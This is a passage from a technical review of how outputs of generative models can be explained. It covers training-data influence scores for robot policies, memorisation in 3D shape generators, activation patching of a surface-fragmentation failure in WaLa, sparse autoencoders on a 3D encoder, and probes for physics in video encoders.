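These results support using the ranking to choose data, but they are weaker evidence about why a model made a particular movement. The table combines all ten movements, so it doesn't show whether the clips that ranked highest for rolling improve rolling more than floating. The experiment also concerns the effect of fine-tuning clips, so it can't identify the videos from which Wan first learned to make a ball roll.

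### From a demonstration to a robot's success

A robot's loss on recorded actions is a poor measure of its success at a task. Even when every demonstration in a dataset shows a person completing the task, some can make the trained robot fail more often. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates how each demonstration affects the robot's expected return $J$, where a successful attempt counts as 1 and a failed one as −1.

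CUPID avoids the need for a gradient through the physical world with a standard result from reinforcement learning. The probability of an attempt is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the world's probabilities for what happens next. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on the network's weights. For an attempt $\tau$ with return $R(\tau)$, observations $o'$ and actions $a'$, this gives

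$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{(o',a')\in\tau}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a'\mid o')\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a'\mid o')$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action. CUPID estimates how each moment of a demonstration $\xi$ affected the log-probability of each action in the attempt. It adds up these action influences $\Psi_a$, divides by the length $N$ of the attempt and weights the result by the return:

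$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{N}\sum_{(o',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(o,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((o',a'),(o,a)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a robot makes three attempts at a task. For one demonstration, the length-adjusted sums are 3 and 1 in the two successful attempts and 6 in the failed one. The demonstration made the robot's actions more likely in all three attempts, but its score is (3 + 1 − 6)/3, or about −0.67. CUPID would mark it for removal because it contributed more to the failure than to the two successes combined.

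### Replacing the probability of an action

Diffusion policies don't provide the log-probability that this formula needs, because they generate an action over many denoising steps. The denoising loss seems a natural replacement, since it is related to a lower bound on the log-probability. But when Agia and colleagues tried it, the training moments with the highest scores rarely resembled the moments they were supposed to explain. They used the squared size of the predicted noise instead:

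$$\ell_{\text{square}}(o,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,i}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(a_i, o, i)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the action with noise added for step $i$. The formula doesn't compare the prediction with the correct noise, which Agia and colleagues acknowledge may seem counterintuitive. They cite earlier experiments in which scores of this kind predicted the effect of removing an example better than scores based on the loss. They also cite a theoretical analysis that links these scores more closely than loss-based ones to the change in the model's whole distribution of outputs. The formula also takes little compute, because each moment needs only one gradient, which they average over 64 draws of noise and step.

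CUPID's score does not follow exactly from its derivation, because it uses the size of the predicted noise in place of the probability of an action. The score's accuracy therefore has to be tested by experiment.

### What removing demonstrations did to the robots

In the most informative experiment, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf. People demonstrated a horizontal pull when the book stood alone, and a vertical pull when another book lay on top, so that the upper book wouldn't fall. Agia and colleagues deliberately linked these movements to the background. Of the 80 demonstrations with a white background, 60 showed the horizontal pull, while all 40 with a dark background showed the vertical one.

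In tests against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when a book was on top, and it succeeded in 44% of 25 attempts. CUPID gave low scores to the demonstrations that combined a white background with a horizontal pull, and a robot trained on the data CUPID selected succeeded in 84% of attempts. The difference is about three times its standard error. Demo-SCORE, a method that learns to distinguish situations in successful attempts from those in failed ones, appeared to attribute the failures to the upper book instead.

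This is good evidence for the training-data view because Agia and colleagues planted the cause themselves and so knew the right answer. The scores led to the correct demonstrations, and changing the dataset changed the behaviour. However, CUPID only ranks demonstrations, so a person still has to notice that the harmful ones share a white background. Agia and colleagues leave interpreting influential demonstrations to future work.

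In a second task, the robot had to move a box under a shelf. Two-thirds of the 120 demonstrations showed it sliding the box, and the others showed it picking the box up first. Agia and colleagues then redistributed the weight inside the box so that sliding became unreliable. The original robot always slid the box and failed every time. CUPID could still trace these failures to the sliding demonstrations, and robots trained on its selections succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

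Results in simulation depended on the task. For a simple lifting task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, so most of the data was redundant. For the Square task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse. Data that people had rated higher in quality didn't always lead to better performance.

The ranking also depends on how many attempts the robot makes first. In two of the simulated tasks, the ranking stabilized after about 25 to 50 attempts, and in the hardest one, which needed two arms, after 50 to 100.

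### Extending the method to π0

CUPID's own policies were small and learned one task each. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATHENA*, adapted the method to the much larger π0 and to as many as 50 tasks at once. Because π0 uses flow matching, they measure the size of its predicted velocity instead of its predicted noise:

$$f(o,a) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t,o,t)\big\rVert^2$$

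ATHENA uses this number only for the robot's own attempts and keeps the ordinary flow-matching loss for the demonstrations, whereas CUPID applies its replacement to both.

Most of the work on ATHENA went into reducing the computation. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the gradient for one token has a million entries, but it is the product of two lists of 1,000 numbers. ATHENA compresses the two lists before multiplying them, so it never builds the full gradient. It also approximates the Hessian by keeping only the directions in which the compressed gradients vary most. For 50 tasks with about 560,500 recorded moments, the estimated computing time fell from 8,055 GPU-hours to 26.

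Training on many tasks creates another problem, because scores from different tasks aren't comparable. Xu and colleagues used one ranking to select two-thirds of the demonstrations for six tasks, and the selection included 115 of the 120 for picking up fruit but only 13 of the 120 for stacking bowls. ATHENA therefore ranks each demonstration twice, by its influence on its own task and by its influence on the others, and multiplies the two ranks. This gives a balanced selection, but the combined score no longer estimates how much any particular result would change.

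In simulation, removing the lowest-ranked 10% of 2,500 demonstrations raised the average success rate from 43.42% to 44.70% in scenes like those in the training data, and from 15.44% to 17.72% in scenes with random changes. Xu and colleagues report that removing demonstrations at random also brought some improvement, so the ranking can explain only part of this small gain.

On a physical robot with two arms, the difference was larger:

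| Demonstrations used for six tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| All 720 | 60.0% |
| Random two-thirds | 50.0% |
| Two-thirds chosen by ATHENA | 68.0% |

Each figure comes from 150 attempts, so the standard error of a difference is between 5 and 6 percentage points. The advantage over random selection is therefore clear, but the advantage over the full dataset could be due to chance.

### Copies of training shapes

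For 3D shapes, researchers have mostly asked the narrower question of whether a generated object copies one from the training data. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) first tested how reliably seven distance measures find such copies. They used 133 generated chairs, cars, aeroplanes and tables and checked by eye whether the nearest training shape was nearly identical. The most accurate was the Light Field Distance, which compares the outlines of two objects from ten viewpoints.

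Even an original chair resembles some chair in a large dataset, so a small distance alone doesn't show copying. Pu and colleagues therefore also measured the distance from real shapes held out of the training set to their nearest training shapes. They compared the two groups of distances with the Mann–Whitney test, which gives a score $Z_U$. A negative score means that the generated shapes tend to be closer to the training set than the held-out shapes are.

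On chairs, the older model LAS-Diffusion scored −7.02 and visibly copied training shapes. With 100 shapes in each group, this score means that a generated chair was closer to the training set than an unseen chair was in about 79% of pairs. The largest version of TRELLIS, measured against its own, much more varied training set, scored −2.19, or about 59% of pairs. Pu and colleagues judged that TRELLIS produces reasonably new shapes, although larger versions of the model scored more negatively.

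Researchers trained their own text-to-3D models and changed one factor at a time to find out what causes copying. More varied categories, more detailed prompts and larger models increased copying, while larger datasets reduced it. Copying was highest at a moderate strength of classifier-free guidance. Using more vectors to represent each shape and randomly rotating the training shapes both reduced copying.

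They also trained an image model and a 3D model on the same 50,000 objects, with one picture of each object for the image model. Both used the same prompts and the same kind of network. The Light Field Distance doesn't apply to single pictures, so the comparison relied on two image-recognition models, SSCD and DINOv2:

| Distance used for $Z_U$ | Image model | 3D model |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD | −8.71 | 2.49 |
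| DINOv2 | 8.58 | 15.70 |
| Light Field Distance | not applicable | −5.60 |

The image generator appears to copy more than the 3D generator when measured with either image-recognition model. But both models did poorly at finding copied 3D shapes in the earlier test. They also give the 3D generator positive scores, whereas the Light Field Distance gives it a clearly negative one. The finding that images are easier to memorise is therefore plausible, but it depends on weak measures for 3D shapes.

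### Why the nearest shape is not a cause

Every shape, even a real chair that the model has never seen, has a nearest neighbour in the training set, so being nearest doesn't by itself show that a training shape contributed to the output. If the dataset contains many similar chairs, the model might generate the same chair even if it had been trained without the nearest one.

Training data better explains a near-exact copy of an unusual object, because the model is unlikely to have produced the same details by chance. Even then, the training shape is only part of the explanation, since copying also depends on how developers train the model. Randomly rotating the training shapes reduced copying even though the objects themselves stayed the same.

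The robot experiments provide more direct evidence that similarity and influence differ. Agia and colleagues also tested a method that ranks demonstrations by their similarity to the robot's successful attempts, and it consistently performed worse than CUPID in the simulated tasks.

### Testing the scores by retraining

The most direct test of an influence score is to do the training run whose result it predicts. Motive and ATHENA pass a basic version of this test, because training on high-scoring data produced better models than training on a random selection of the same size. But a ranking can be useful overall even if many of its individual scores are wrong.

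One reason is that the formula considers each example separately. Suppose a robot has only two demonstrations of how to open a drawer, and they are almost identical. Removing either has little effect because the other remains, so both may receive low scores, even though the robot might not learn to open the drawer if both were removed. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that CUPID ignores such interactions.

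The rankings also help choose training data for models other than the one used to compute them, which is another difficulty for this view. Demonstrations that CUPID selected with a small policy improved π0 as well. ATHENA's scores came from π0, but removing the lowest-ranked 10% of demonstrations helped its successor π0.5 more, raising π0.5's success rate in familiar scenes from 57.00% to 67.30%. If the scores mainly described how π0 had used each demonstration, π0 should have benefited most.

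Agia and colleagues suggest that the selections improve other models because they remove poor demonstrations that would harm almost any policy. If so, the scores are more useful for choosing data but less specific as explanations of one model. For π0.5, Xu and colleagues compared their selection only with training on the full dataset, so some of the gain may come from training on fewer demonstrations.

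A stricter test would examine a single output. A researcher could fine-tune a video model on a known set of clips, generate a video of a rolling ball, and use the scores to predict how a measure of the ball's movement would change without the 100 highest-ranked clips. The researcher would then retrain the model separately without those clips, without 100 random clips and without the 100 clips most similar to the video, generating the video again each time from the same starting noise. Because training is partly random, the researcher would also need to train several models on all the clips to see how much the video varies anyway. The scores would pass if the predicted changes matched the actual ones across many such sets of removed clips.

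The bookshelf experiment comes closest to explaining a single output by its training data, because it concerned a specific mistake. The other experiments in Motive, CUPID and ATHENA mainly measured average performance, which doesn't explain why a particular clip or movement turned out as it did.

### When the training data is secret

Researchers can use influence scores to compare only the examples they have. Wu and colleagues chose to study fine-tuning partly because large pretraining datasets are inaccessible. Xu and colleagues warn that scores from fine-tuning may not apply to a robot model's earlier training. Pu and colleagues couldn't calculate $Z_U$ for some recent 3D models because the training and test sets weren't available.

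Some clip will always rank first, but the most influential of 10,000 public clips may have contributed almost nothing compared with what Wan had already learned from its much larger training set. An outsider can't tell from the ranking alone whether this is the case.

Developers could make some of this research possible by publishing compressed gradients instead of their videos. Motive compresses each clip's gradient to 512 numbers, so the gradients for a billion clips would take up about one terabyte at two bytes per number. Outsiders could use them to find out which clips influenced an output, although the developer would still have to reveal what the clips show. Calculating the gradients would require a forward and backward pass for every clip, and before publishing them, the developer would have to check that they don't reveal private or copyrighted material.

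## The view that explanations must come from inside the model, tested on 3D shape models

Explanations based on the prompt or the training data link an output to something outside the model, but they don't show how the network got from one to the other. On a third view, an explanation must identify the internal steps that produced the output, and the evidence must come from changing those steps.

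Suppose a 3D generator leaves a leg off a chair. If a different prompt brings the leg back, the prompt made a difference, but the network could have lost the leg in many ways. If replacing a single activation brings the leg back while the prompt, noise and weights stay the same, that rules out most of them. A developer then also knows where to repair the model.

Rerunning a model with a changed prompt can also show what caused an output, so internal changes are not the only way to find out. It is more plausible that only internal changes can show how the network produced the output. To test this claim, researchers need a clearly measurable failure and a very similar run that succeeds. Models that reconstruct 3D surfaces can provide both.

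### Surfaces that break into pieces

*Meltdown* (Plattner, Paischer and colleagues, 2026) studies two diffusion models, WaLa and Make-A-Shape, that generate an object's surface from a point cloud. A point cloud is a set of positions measured on the object, for example by a laser scanner. In surgical navigation and self-driving cars, the cloud often contains few points, so the model has to fill in the rest of the surface from what it learned in training.

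Moving the points slightly along the surface can make the generated object break into hundreds of pieces. Plattner and colleagues call this failure Meltdown and measure it by the number of connected pieces, $C$, which is 1 for an intact object. A program can count the pieces without a second model or a person judging the shape.

Their main example is a sphere. They spread 400 points evenly over it, then made a second cloud by nudging each point at random and pushing it back onto the surface. A control value $\rho$ moves every point from its first position ($\rho=0$) towards its second ($\rho=1$). With the starting noise held fixed, $C$ jumps from 1 to around 100 or more as $\rho$ increases.

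Plattner and colleagues then looked for the failure in 1,030 household objects from Google Scanned Objects (GSO) and 381 jet engine brackets from a dataset called SimJEB. For each object, their search had three steps:

1. Find the smallest number of points, from a fixed list, that gives a connected surface.
2. Nudge these points at random and return them to the surface.
3. Move the original points gradually towards the nudged ones, and find the smallest movement that breaks the output.

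With WaLa, the search broke 89.9% of the household objects and 92.4% of the brackets. In a smaller test with Make-A-Shape, it broke all 130 household objects and all 30 brackets. Failures may be much rarer in ordinary use, because these rates come from a deliberate search that starts with barely enough points for a connected surface.

### What the input already explains

Before examining the denoising network, Plattner and colleagues looked for a property of the point cloud that predicts the failure. They used the Riesz energy, which rises when points crowd together:

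$$E_2(P) = \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert^2}$$

A pair of points 0.1 apart adds four times as much to the energy as a pair 0.2 apart. In tests with 400 points, none of the 675 runs with energy less than 1% above that of the even cloud broke. Of the 765 runs with energy more than 20% above it, 762 broke.

When one cloud fails and another doesn't, the failing cloud has the higher energy at least 98% of the time. The encoder, which turns the cloud into the condition for the denoising network, passes this information on. How much its output for a cloud differs from its output for the even cloud distinguishes the failing cloud from the other about as well, 97% to 98% of the time.

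One explanation from outside the network is therefore that the points were too uneven. Unevenness predicts the failure almost perfectly, and a user could act on this explanation by scanning the object more evenly. But it doesn't show where in the network uneven points lead to a broken surface, and it helps little if the user can't scan the object again. Plattner and colleagues tried to even out the points with a standard program, which helped slightly at first but made the point cloud worse when it ran longer. All six runs at each of four settings still produced a broken sphere.

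### Searching for the activation that restores the shape

Plattner and colleagues used activation patching to locate the failure inside WaLa. They copied activations from a run on the even cloud into runs on the uneven cloud, one activation per run.

WaLa's network has 32 blocks, and the researchers used 8 denoising steps. The condition enters each block in two ways, through cross-attention and through values that rescale the activations. This gives 32 × 8 × 2 = 512 cells to patch.

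Only one patch restored a connected sphere. It replaced the cross-attention output in block 4 (the fifth block, counting from 0) at the first denoising step. This output is called a write because the block adds it to the residual stream, the running activations that pass from one block to the next. The write is a table of about two million numbers, with one row for each of 1,728 tokens.

A broader scan covered 19 activations per block at every step, or 4,864 patches for each of three starting noises. At the first step, replacing the entire residual stream entering block 3 did not restore the sphere, presumably because blocks 3 and 4 still received the uneven condition. After block 4, replacing the entire stream restored the sphere, but replacing any single component's output did not, so the later blocks appear to carry forward a failure that began earlier.

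The patch in block 4 gave a sphere as good as one from the even cloud. Patches to the feed-forward layers of the first or last block also restored a connected surface at seven later cells, but those spheres were less regular. Patching self-attention didn't help at any block or step.

### The direction of the change

Because a patch replaces the whole write, it doesn't show which part of the write matters. Plattner and colleagues therefore examined the drift, the difference between the writes in the two runs:

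$$dY = Y_{\text{uneven}} - Y_{\text{even}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The sum on the right is a singular value decomposition, which splits a table into simple patterns. Each $v_i$ is a direction in the activations, $u_i$ gives how far each token moves along it, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the pattern's overall strength. The patterns run from strongest to weakest. The researchers subtracted the $m$ strongest from the write:

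$$Y' = Y_{\text{uneven}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

For example, suppose one token's row of the write is (4, 1, 2) in the even run and (4, 3, 2.1) in the uneven run, so its drift is (0, 2, 0.1). If the strongest direction of drift across all tokens lies along the second number, removing the drift in that direction from the uneven run's row gives (4, 1, 2.1). This removes most of the difference between the runs and leaves the other two numbers unchanged.

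Removing the 5 strongest patterns restored none of 100 runs with different starting noises. Removing 10 restored 76, and removing 20 restored all 100. Removing every pattern would be the same as the original patch, so the method should work once enough are removed. The new finding is that 20 are enough in a space with 1,152 dimensions.

Any change of that size might have had the same effect by disturbing the run. In the experiments on motion in Wan, a random change of the same size produced nearly two-thirds of the measured effect. Plattner and colleagues therefore tried four other changes to the write, each at strengths or ranks corresponding to $m$ = 5, 10, 20 and 50.

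| Change to the write | Same size as removing the drift | Runs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Shift along random directions at right angles to the main drift | Yes | 0 of 1,200 |
| Shrink the whole write | Yes | 0 of 400 |
| Add random noise | Yes | 0 of 1,200 |
| Keep only the write's own strongest patterns | No | 0 of 400 |

The main text describes all four controls as matched in magnitude, but according to an appendix, the last one was not. The other three are still strong evidence that the direction of the change matters.

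WaLa also produces a sphere if the write is set to zero. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, since 31 other cross-attention layers and the rescaling values still supply the condition. In the uneven run, the write does harm because of its drift.

Make-A-Shape has only 8 cross-attention layers. At the tested value of $\rho$, 25 of 100 unmodified runs produced an intact sphere. Keeping only the 5 or 10 strongest patterns of the corresponding write raised this to 99, while setting the write to zero lowered it to 8. The failure occurs in a similar place in both models, but a repair that works in one can make the failure more common in the other.

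### A correlate and a one-way patch

While looking for a simple warning sign, Plattner and colleagues found that the spectral entropy of the write rises steadily as the points become more uneven. It measures how widely the write's strength is spread over its patterns. The formula is the same as for the entropy of attention weights, with these shares in place of the weights:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

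Here the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the write. The patch that restores the sphere also keeps the entropy low, so someone who saw only these curves could easily conclude that high entropy breaks the surface.

Spectral entropy can warn of the failure, but the controls show that it doesn't cause it. Removing 20 patterns of the drift restored every run, though it barely changed the entropy, from 1.639 to 1.613. Keeping only the write's 20 strongest patterns lowered the entropy further, to 1.582, but restored none of the runs.

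The second caution comes from reversing the patch. When the researchers put the write from the uneven run into the even run, the sphere stayed intact. It also stayed intact when they did this with the cross-attention writes in the other blocks and at the other steps. They conclude that the write in block 4 can be used to control the failure but is not enough to cause it by itself.

Patches to the residual stream suggest why. Replacing the stream entering block 4 with its uneven version did not break the sphere either, but replacing the stream leaving block 4 did. Together with the earlier patches, these results fit a simple pattern:

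| Residual stream entering block 4 | Write in block 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| From even points | From even points | Sphere |
| From uneven points | From even points | Sphere |
| From even points | From uneven points | Sphere |
| From uneven points | From uneven points | Pieces |

If this reading is right, the failure needs both parts, and correcting either one prevents it. Correcting the write is therefore enough to prevent the failure, even though the write is only part of the cause. A search that only restores healthy activations, and never transfers unhealthy ones, can't distinguish a partial cause like this from a complete one.

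### How a small difference grows

Plattner and colleagues attribute the sudden jump in $C$ to the denoising process, in which the partly denoised latent behaves like a ball on a slope that divides into two valleys, one leading to a sphere and the other to fragments. The write shifts the latent slightly before the slope divides, and the later steps enlarge the difference. In 1,000 runs at $\rho=0.4$, the latents formed one group after the first step and two groups from the second step onwards.

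If this account is right, random noise added near the division should push some broken runs back towards the sphere. The researchers added noise at each of the 8 steps and at two strengths, and none of the 96 runs recovered. Noise at the point of division hardly changed the number of pieces. They think the boundary between the valleys is too sharp for random noise to carry a run across. They may be right, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

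They also tried 24 new starting noises at $\rho=0.4$, and each produced at least 134 pieces. This is hard to reconcile with the 1,000 runs at the same value, some of which ended in one valley and some in the other. The evidence for where the failure occurs is therefore stronger than the evidence for this account of how it grows.

### Repairing the output without a healthy run

Removing the drift requires a successful run on the same object, which a user whose reconstruction has failed doesn't have. Plattner and colleagues designed a repair called PowerRemap that needs only the write itself. It keeps the write's patterns and replaces each singular value:

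$$\sigma_i' = \frac{\sigma_i^{\gamma}}{\sigma_1^{\gamma-1}}$$

If the singular values are 10, 9 and 5 and $\gamma=2$, the new values are $10^2/10 = 10$, $9^2/10 = 8.1$ and $5^2/10 = 2.5$. The strongest pattern is unchanged and the weakest shrinks most. The spectral entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.80.

| Model and dataset | Objects that failed | Restored by PowerRemap |
|---|---|---|
| WaLa, GSO | 926 | 910 (98.3%) |
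| WaLa, SimJEB | 352 | 344 (97.7%) |
| Make-A-Shape, GSO | 130 | 110 (84.6%) |
| Make-A-Shape, SimJEB | 30 | 25 (83.3%) |

An object counts as restored if it comes out in one piece, even if its shape is inaccurate. For Make-A-Shape, the researchers tried ten values of $\gamma$ on each object and counted it as restored if any of them worked. The search had also stopped at the smallest movement that broke each object, so all of these point clouds were close to ones that worked. Trying ten random changes of similar size on each object would show how many recover by chance.

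For WaLa, the researchers used $\gamma=100$. In the example above, that would reduce the second singular value from 9 to about 0.0003, leaving almost only the strongest pattern. Since WaLa's sphere also recovers when the write is set to zero, PowerRemap's success on WaLa is better evidence that the write is the right place to intervene than that the drift directions are responsible. Setting the write to zero for the same 926 household objects would help separate these two explanations.

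The location also depends somewhat on the kind of intervention. In a sweep of WaLa's cross-attention and feed-forward layers, PowerRemap restored a good sphere at three places, all at the first denoising step: the write in block 4, the cross-attention write in block 3, and the feed-forward layer in block 0. Patching in the healthy activation had failed at the last two.

### Features in a shape encoder

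Patching worked on WaLa because the researchers already had a specific failure to explain. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for structure without starting from a known failure. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies an SAE to Dora-VAE and describes this as the first use of SAEs on 3D data.

Dora-VAE is a variational autoencoder for 3D objects. In this study, each object had 4,096 latents of 64 numbers, and each latent belonged to a point on the object's surface. Miao and colleagues encoded about 53,000 objects and trained an SAE with 512 features. On average, 8 features were active for each latent.

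Because every latent has a position, the researchers could colour each point of an object by how strongly a feature was active there. Many features were active in bands across one axis. Feature 313 was active mainly near one end of the z-axis. Some features seemed to respond to edges or to smooth surfaces facing a particular way, and the researchers labelled others as unknown. The positional features mostly indicated whether a point lay in a certain region, although three features that each increased steadily along one axis could have described every position.

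To find out whether the decoder uses the features, they removed a fraction $t$ of feature $j$ from every latent, where $f_j$ is the feature's strength and $d_j$ its direction:

$$z' = z - t\, f_j\, d_j$$

As they removed feature 313, parts of the object disappeared from one place and emerged in another, without sliding across the space between. In another experiment, they exchanged feature 363 for feature 426 at the same strength:

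$$z' = z - f_{363}\, d_{363} + f_{363}\, d_{426}$$

Both features mark regions along the y-axis. In one scene, exchanging them raised a cobblestone path to the region marked by feature 426 without changing the path's form. This is more informative than removing a feature, which can damage a shape for many reasons, because the exchange produced a specific change that would be expected from the features' names.

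The researchers then measured how the reconstruction error changed in 848,000 ablations, 16 for each object, as $t$ went from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The error usually rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. For ablations with a larger total effect, the quick rise was sharper and tended to come about halfway through. For ablations with a small effect, it came earlier or later, depending on the feature.

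Miao and colleagues infer that Dora-VAE stores position as discrete states, with features that are effectively on or off. They suggest that training produces these states because it adjusts a feature's direction most when the feature is already strong. They also speculate that the model shifts interference between overlapping features onto the less important ones, which would explain the early and late jumps.

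The interventions show that the decoder responds to these directions, often abruptly, but they are weaker evidence about how the model stores position. An SAE has to rebuild each latent from a few features, so it may divide space into regions even if the latents vary smoothly. Dora-VAE also receives its coordinates as a positional encoding, usually a set of repeating waves, which could contribute to the bands.

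The abrupt changes could also come from the decoder, which estimates whether each point in space is inside the object. A gradual change in a latent can have little visible effect until that estimate flips. A control like those used on WaLa would move the latents equally far in a random direction. If the error followed the same curve, the abrupt changes would not be specific to the features.

### Whether a second autoencoder finds the same features

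Miao and colleagues also trained ten SAEs on different subsets of the data, rotated the features of one to line up with those of another, and averaged the cosine similarity of the paired features. Identical directions would score 1. With 512 features and 8 active, the average was 0.297.

Random directions would score about the same. If the pairs are arbitrary, the best rotation of $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions gives an average similarity of roughly

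$$\frac{8}{3\pi}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

In 64 dimensions, the formula gives 0.42 for 256 features, 0.30 for 512 and 0.21 for 1,024. The researchers report 0.421 for 256 features and 0.208 for 1,024. Pairing similar features before the rotation would raise the chance level further.

The comparison therefore gives no evidence that another SAE would find feature 313. Miao and colleagues suggest that agreement is low because there are many ways to divide the same space into regions. If so, the exact regions depend partly on the SAE, even if the decoder responds to them. Researchers can use one SAE to find directions worth testing, but a claim about the states that Dora-VAE itself uses would need to hold across several SAEs.

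### Looking for a fault without changing the computation

Caytuiro and Sipiran (2025), in *Symmetry Matters*, studied another visible fault in generated shapes, a lack of symmetry between left and right. They tested eight models that generate point clouds of aeroplanes, cars and chairs without a prompt. Their score compares a cloud $P$ with its mirror image $R(P)$:

$$\text{NSCD}(P) = \frac{\text{CD}(P, R(P))}{\text{diag}(P)^2}$$

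CD is the Chamfer distance, the average squared distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, summed over both directions. The score divides it by the squared diagonal of the object's bounding box, so large objects don't score worse because of their size. A lower score means a more symmetrical shape.

Aeroplanes in the training data had an average symmetry score of 0.0101, where lower means more symmetrical. Those generated by PVD and DiT-3D averaged 0.0155 and 0.0262, while XCube's came close to the data at 0.0106. To test whether the models had merely copied imperfections in the data, Caytuiro and Sipiran made the training objects more symmetrical and retrained all eight models. The models' average symmetry moved closer to that of their training data in only 5 of 24 combinations of model and object type. SLIDE 3D's score for aeroplanes worsened from 0.0123 to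 0.119.

Caytuiro and Sipiran conclude that the learned generative process contributes to the asymmetry. The results support this, but the score worsened almost tenfold, which may also mean that the retraining went badly for other reasons.

They then looked for signs of the fault earlier in the process. For the models that denoise point clouds, they mirrored the starting noise and compared the two shapes that resulted. They expected a model that respected reflection to turn mirrored noise into a mirrored shape, and found that the difference was never zero. But their formula, as printed, compares the shapes without mirroring one of them back, so even a model that respected reflection perfectly would score above zero whenever its shape was asymmetrical. Such a model could also still produce asymmetrical shapes, because mirrored noises could give a lopsided chair and its mirror image.

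For LION, which generates in a latent space, they measured the distance between the latents of a shape and its mirror image, relative to the distance between random pairs. Training on the more symmetrical data reduced this relative distance for all three types of object. If the table's scale applies to these figures, the relative distance for aeroplanes was only about 0.12% before retraining. The latents of a shape and its mirror image would then have been close already, which would contradict the conclusion that LION doesn't treat them as nearly equivalent.

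Caytuiro and Sipiran say explicitly that they don't identify circuits or causal components. Their tests can suggest where asymmetry becomes visible, but they ran every model without altering its internal computation. Their remedy is to train on half-objects and mirror the generated half. This makes the output symmetrical by construction, so it can't reveal why the original models failed.

### From points to prompts and pictures

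The experiments on WaLa, Make-A-Shape and Dora-VAE all involve reconstructing objects from points. Plattner and colleagues say it is unverified whether their findings transfer to picture-to-3D generators or to flow-matching models. Unlike WaLa, TRELLIS generates 3D shapes from pictures and uses flow matching.

Changing attention can alter the shapes that TRELLIS generates. Sun and colleagues did this to morph one object smoothly into another. When they blended the keys and values from two pictures before computing attention, the part of the latent that forms the head attended to the background, and the shape had local distortions. Computing attention for each picture separately and then blending the results kept attention on the heads and avoided the distortions. This suggests that misplaced attention caused them. But Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the same layers explain an ordinary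 output.

A full patching search would also take much more computation. A model with as many blocks as WaLa but 50 denoising steps instead of 8 would have 6.25 times as many cells to patch and 6.25 times as many steps in each run, so the search would need about 39 times as many passes through the network. Plattner and colleagues also switched off classifier-free guidance, so a search on a model in normal use would need a second pass at each step.

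Finding a suitable pair of runs may be harder than doing the computation. The two point clouds in the sphere experiment described the same object and differed only slightly, so most of the differences between the runs were related to the failure. If a prompt for a four-legged chair produces one with three legs, there may be no nearly identical prompt that produces the same chair with four. A run with a different prompt or starting noise could also change the seat, the back and the style. Copying activations from that run might then add the fourth leg only by replacing the whole chair.

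## Whether what can be read inside a video model controls the video

A video model can generate a clip of a ball that rolls off a table and hangs in the air. Two different faults could produce the same clip. The network may never have computed that the ball should fall, or it may have computed this in one layer without using the result in the layers that determine the picture. A developer might be able to repair the second fault inside the existing model, but the first would probably require more training.

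Physics is a good subject for this question because a simulator provides the true values. A researcher can render a ball moving at a known speed, pass the clip through a model and check whether a probe recovers the speed from the activations. Probing requires many clips with known speeds, but not the two nearly identical runs that activation patching requires.

### Why readable information may go unused

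Suppose a very small model predicts where a ball will be one frame later. Its activations contain two numbers, the ball's position $p$ and its speed $s$, but its output layer gives the speed a weight of zero:

$$\text{next position} = p + 2$$

Three balls at position 10 have speeds of 1, 2 and 3 units per frame, so they should move to 11, 12 and 13. The model puts all three at 12. A probe can still read the speed perfectly from the second number inside the model. Changing that number from 1 to 3 has no effect on the output, which shows that the model doesn't use it.

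Researchers usually score such probes with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The probe in this example scores 1, even though the speed doesn't affect the output. Real networks can hold information they don't use because it arrived with the input and no layer removed it, or they can hold it for another purpose, such as motion blur.

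A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. For example, if all the fast balls in the test clips are red, a probe for speed may be detecting colour instead.

Both problems appear in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026), which studies a video classifier using two bowling clips, one of a strike and one of a gutter ball. The classifier labelled both clips "bowling" with similar scores, 17.0 and 16.5. But the distance between the two clips' activations grew from about 75 at layer 5 to more than 250 at the last layer. The classifier may therefore represent the outcome of the throw, which isn't necessary for labelling the clip.

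But a probe could distinguish the two clips perfectly from the first layer onwards. Chereddy attributes this to superficial differences and acknowledges that background textures could also explain the later findings. One pair of clips isn't enough to separate the effect of the outcome from that of everything else that differs.

### Where physics becomes readable in video encoders

Some of the most detailed work on physics studies encoders, which turn a clip into activations for other programs to use rather than generating video. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the activations of hidden parts of a clip, and VideoMAE-v2 by reconstructing the hidden pixels.

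Their first test used IntPhys, a set of paired clips, one possible and one impossible. In the impossible clip, an object may vanish, change shape while out of sight or jump to another place. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over the whole clip and trained a linear probe to recognise the impossible clips. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers and rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the end. Accuracy rose similarly in the largest VideoMAE-v2, but not reliably in the smaller versions.

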